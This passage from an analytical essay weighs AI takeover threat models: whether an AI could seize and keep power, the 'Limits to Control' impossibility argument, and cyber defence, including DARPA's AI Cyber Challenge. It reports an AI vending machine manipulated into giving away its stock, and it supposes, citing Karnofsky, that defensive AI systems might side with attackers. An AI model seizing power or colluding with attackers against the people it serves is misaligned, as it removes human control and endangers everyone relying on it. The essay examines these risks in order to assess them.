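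By August, Luna had become strict enough to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind it of a policy it had written itself. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a reporter's account of a September visit, when the shop had no customers and was still losing money. It also describes an AI-run vending machine, which Andon Labs had helped set up, that went bankrupt after journalists persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

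These failures had nothing to do with chaos. Luna could have known that the shop needed staff without predicting San Francisco's economy, and a decent calendar would have prevented some of its worst mistakes. Luna started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than those AISI tested, so a newer one might do considerably better.

AI agents can break into a well-protected network yet fail to manage three employees. One likely reason is that hacking gives them faster, clearer feedback. An agent trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether the attempt worked. A manager who is too lenient may not see the harm for weeks, and everyone who benefits will say things are fine. The steps in Karnofsky's account that involve people look more like running the shop. An AI that customers can persuade to part with its stock would have trouble holding a group of human accomplices to a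 secret agreement.

### Keeping power once an AI has it

An AI that gained power would have to keep it, perhaps for a very long time, while the unforeseen effects of its actions built up. *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* describes two ways it might try. In one, the AI is a puppet master that directly operates a huge network of robots and factories. Because it designed them all, it has no reason to fear rebellion and can concentrate on outside threats.

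The psychohistorian comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which Hari Seldon predicts history mathematically and steers it with a few small interventions. Asimov could decide that chaos averages out over a whole galaxy. The essay argues that an AI able to sustain itself without humans would be in Seldon's position but couldn't rely on chaos averaging out. Its models would keep being wrong in important ways, small interventions would be too weak to keep events on course, and larger ones would have even more unintended effects.

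The essay doesn't fully support this claim. In simulations, controllers have used small, well-chosen pushes to keep chaotic weather models away from extremes, although the controllers had perfect models. An AI could also build its own machinery to be predictable, as engineers already do.

One critic replied that the two pictures are ends of a spectrum, and that a superintelligence would be close to the puppet master. The essay's author acknowledged the disagreement and explained that the pictures differ in how much of the world the AI controls directly, not in how chaotic it is. If so, the same AI could move from one picture towards the other. It would have to rely on nudges while it was new and had no robots, but could often give orders once it had taken over the factories and power stations.

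The essay is part of a wider effort to prove that nobody, including the AI itself, could control an advanced AI's long-run effects. *Limits to Control* defines control as influencing a system so that it ends up within a desired set of states. It concerns absolute limits, due to physics or to how signals travel, rather than practical difficulties. The argument applies to AI that keeps learning and maintains its own parts without help from any living thing.

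1. As the AI's parts learn and adapt, they keep having new effects on their surroundings.
2. To control these effects, the AI would have to detect, model and correct them.
3. Absolute limits prevent it from doing this for all of them.
4. Some of the effects it can't control would make the world unfit for humans.
5. So no AI of this kind could remain safe for humans in the long run.

This argument should alarm anyone who hopes chaos will protect us. If it is right, a self-sustaining AI would endanger people even if it wanted to look after them, and humans would not regain control just because the AI lost control of its side effects.

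The step from the third premise to the fourth is the doubtful one. An agent can fail to control many effects and still keep the important ones within tolerable bounds. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems that bear on this, including the good regulator theorem, which shows that a system's simplest optimal controller must behave like a model of that system. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem covers only optimal control, and a controller can be good enough without being optimal.

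The law of requisite variety limits what a controller can do with too few responses. Suppose there are 100 possible disturbances, each needing a different response to produce any given result, and the controller has only ten responses. It can't narrow the possible results to fewer than ten. It therefore can't guarantee one particular result, but the law doesn't prevent it from succeeding if any of the ten is acceptable.

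The length of time matters too. *Limits to Control* uses "long term" to mean forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. An AI with a 0.1% chance of losing power each year would have a 90% chance of keeping it for a century and a 37% chance of keeping it for a thousand years. Its control would almost certainly fail eventually, as the argument predicts, but most people living under it would probably not see that happen.

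A proponent of the argument has told doubters that they bear the burden of proof, because they are in effect claiming that engineers can remove a risk of extinction. It is reasonable to ask for proof from someone who promises that an AI will be safe forever, but this doesn't establish that an AI that had seized power would soon lose it.

### Disruption and defence

Breaking something takes less precision than building a particular future, because there are many ways to break it. But disruption alone doesn't bring power. An AI today depends on people for electricity and computer chips, so an attack that wrecked the economy could destroy the AI too. In Karnofsky's account, the AI systems set up a base of their own before they attack. Setting up a base takes time and gives people more chances to notice.

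Defenders can use AI too. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find and fix flaws that the organisers had planted in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that in the 2025 final they found 54 of 70 flaws and fixed 43, at about $152 per fix. The 27 left unfixed show why defence is hard. Newer systems would presumably do better, but even with a 99% chance of fixing each of 70 flaws, defenders would have about an even chance of missing at least one.

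An attacker would still have to find the surviving flaw and use it before anyone responded. Haigh therefore recommends fixing known weaknesses within hours, watching networks continuously, and being ready to isolate and restore damaged systems. These measures shorten the delay before defenders detect and correct a problem. Defenders may not have much time to prepare, since Haigh expects openly available models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

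*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* discusses a reply by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to a well-known takeover scenario. Buterin would rather make likely targets harder to attack than try to hunt down every attacker, partly because a powerful AI could use a central surveillance system for its own ends. One participant in the discussion doubts that people would build such defences early enough, and notes that even COVID-19 didn't lead them to shut down risky virus research.

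Karnofsky raises the worse possibility that the AI systems people rely on for defence might side with the attackers. Using more AI to guard a network would then give the attackers more access to it.
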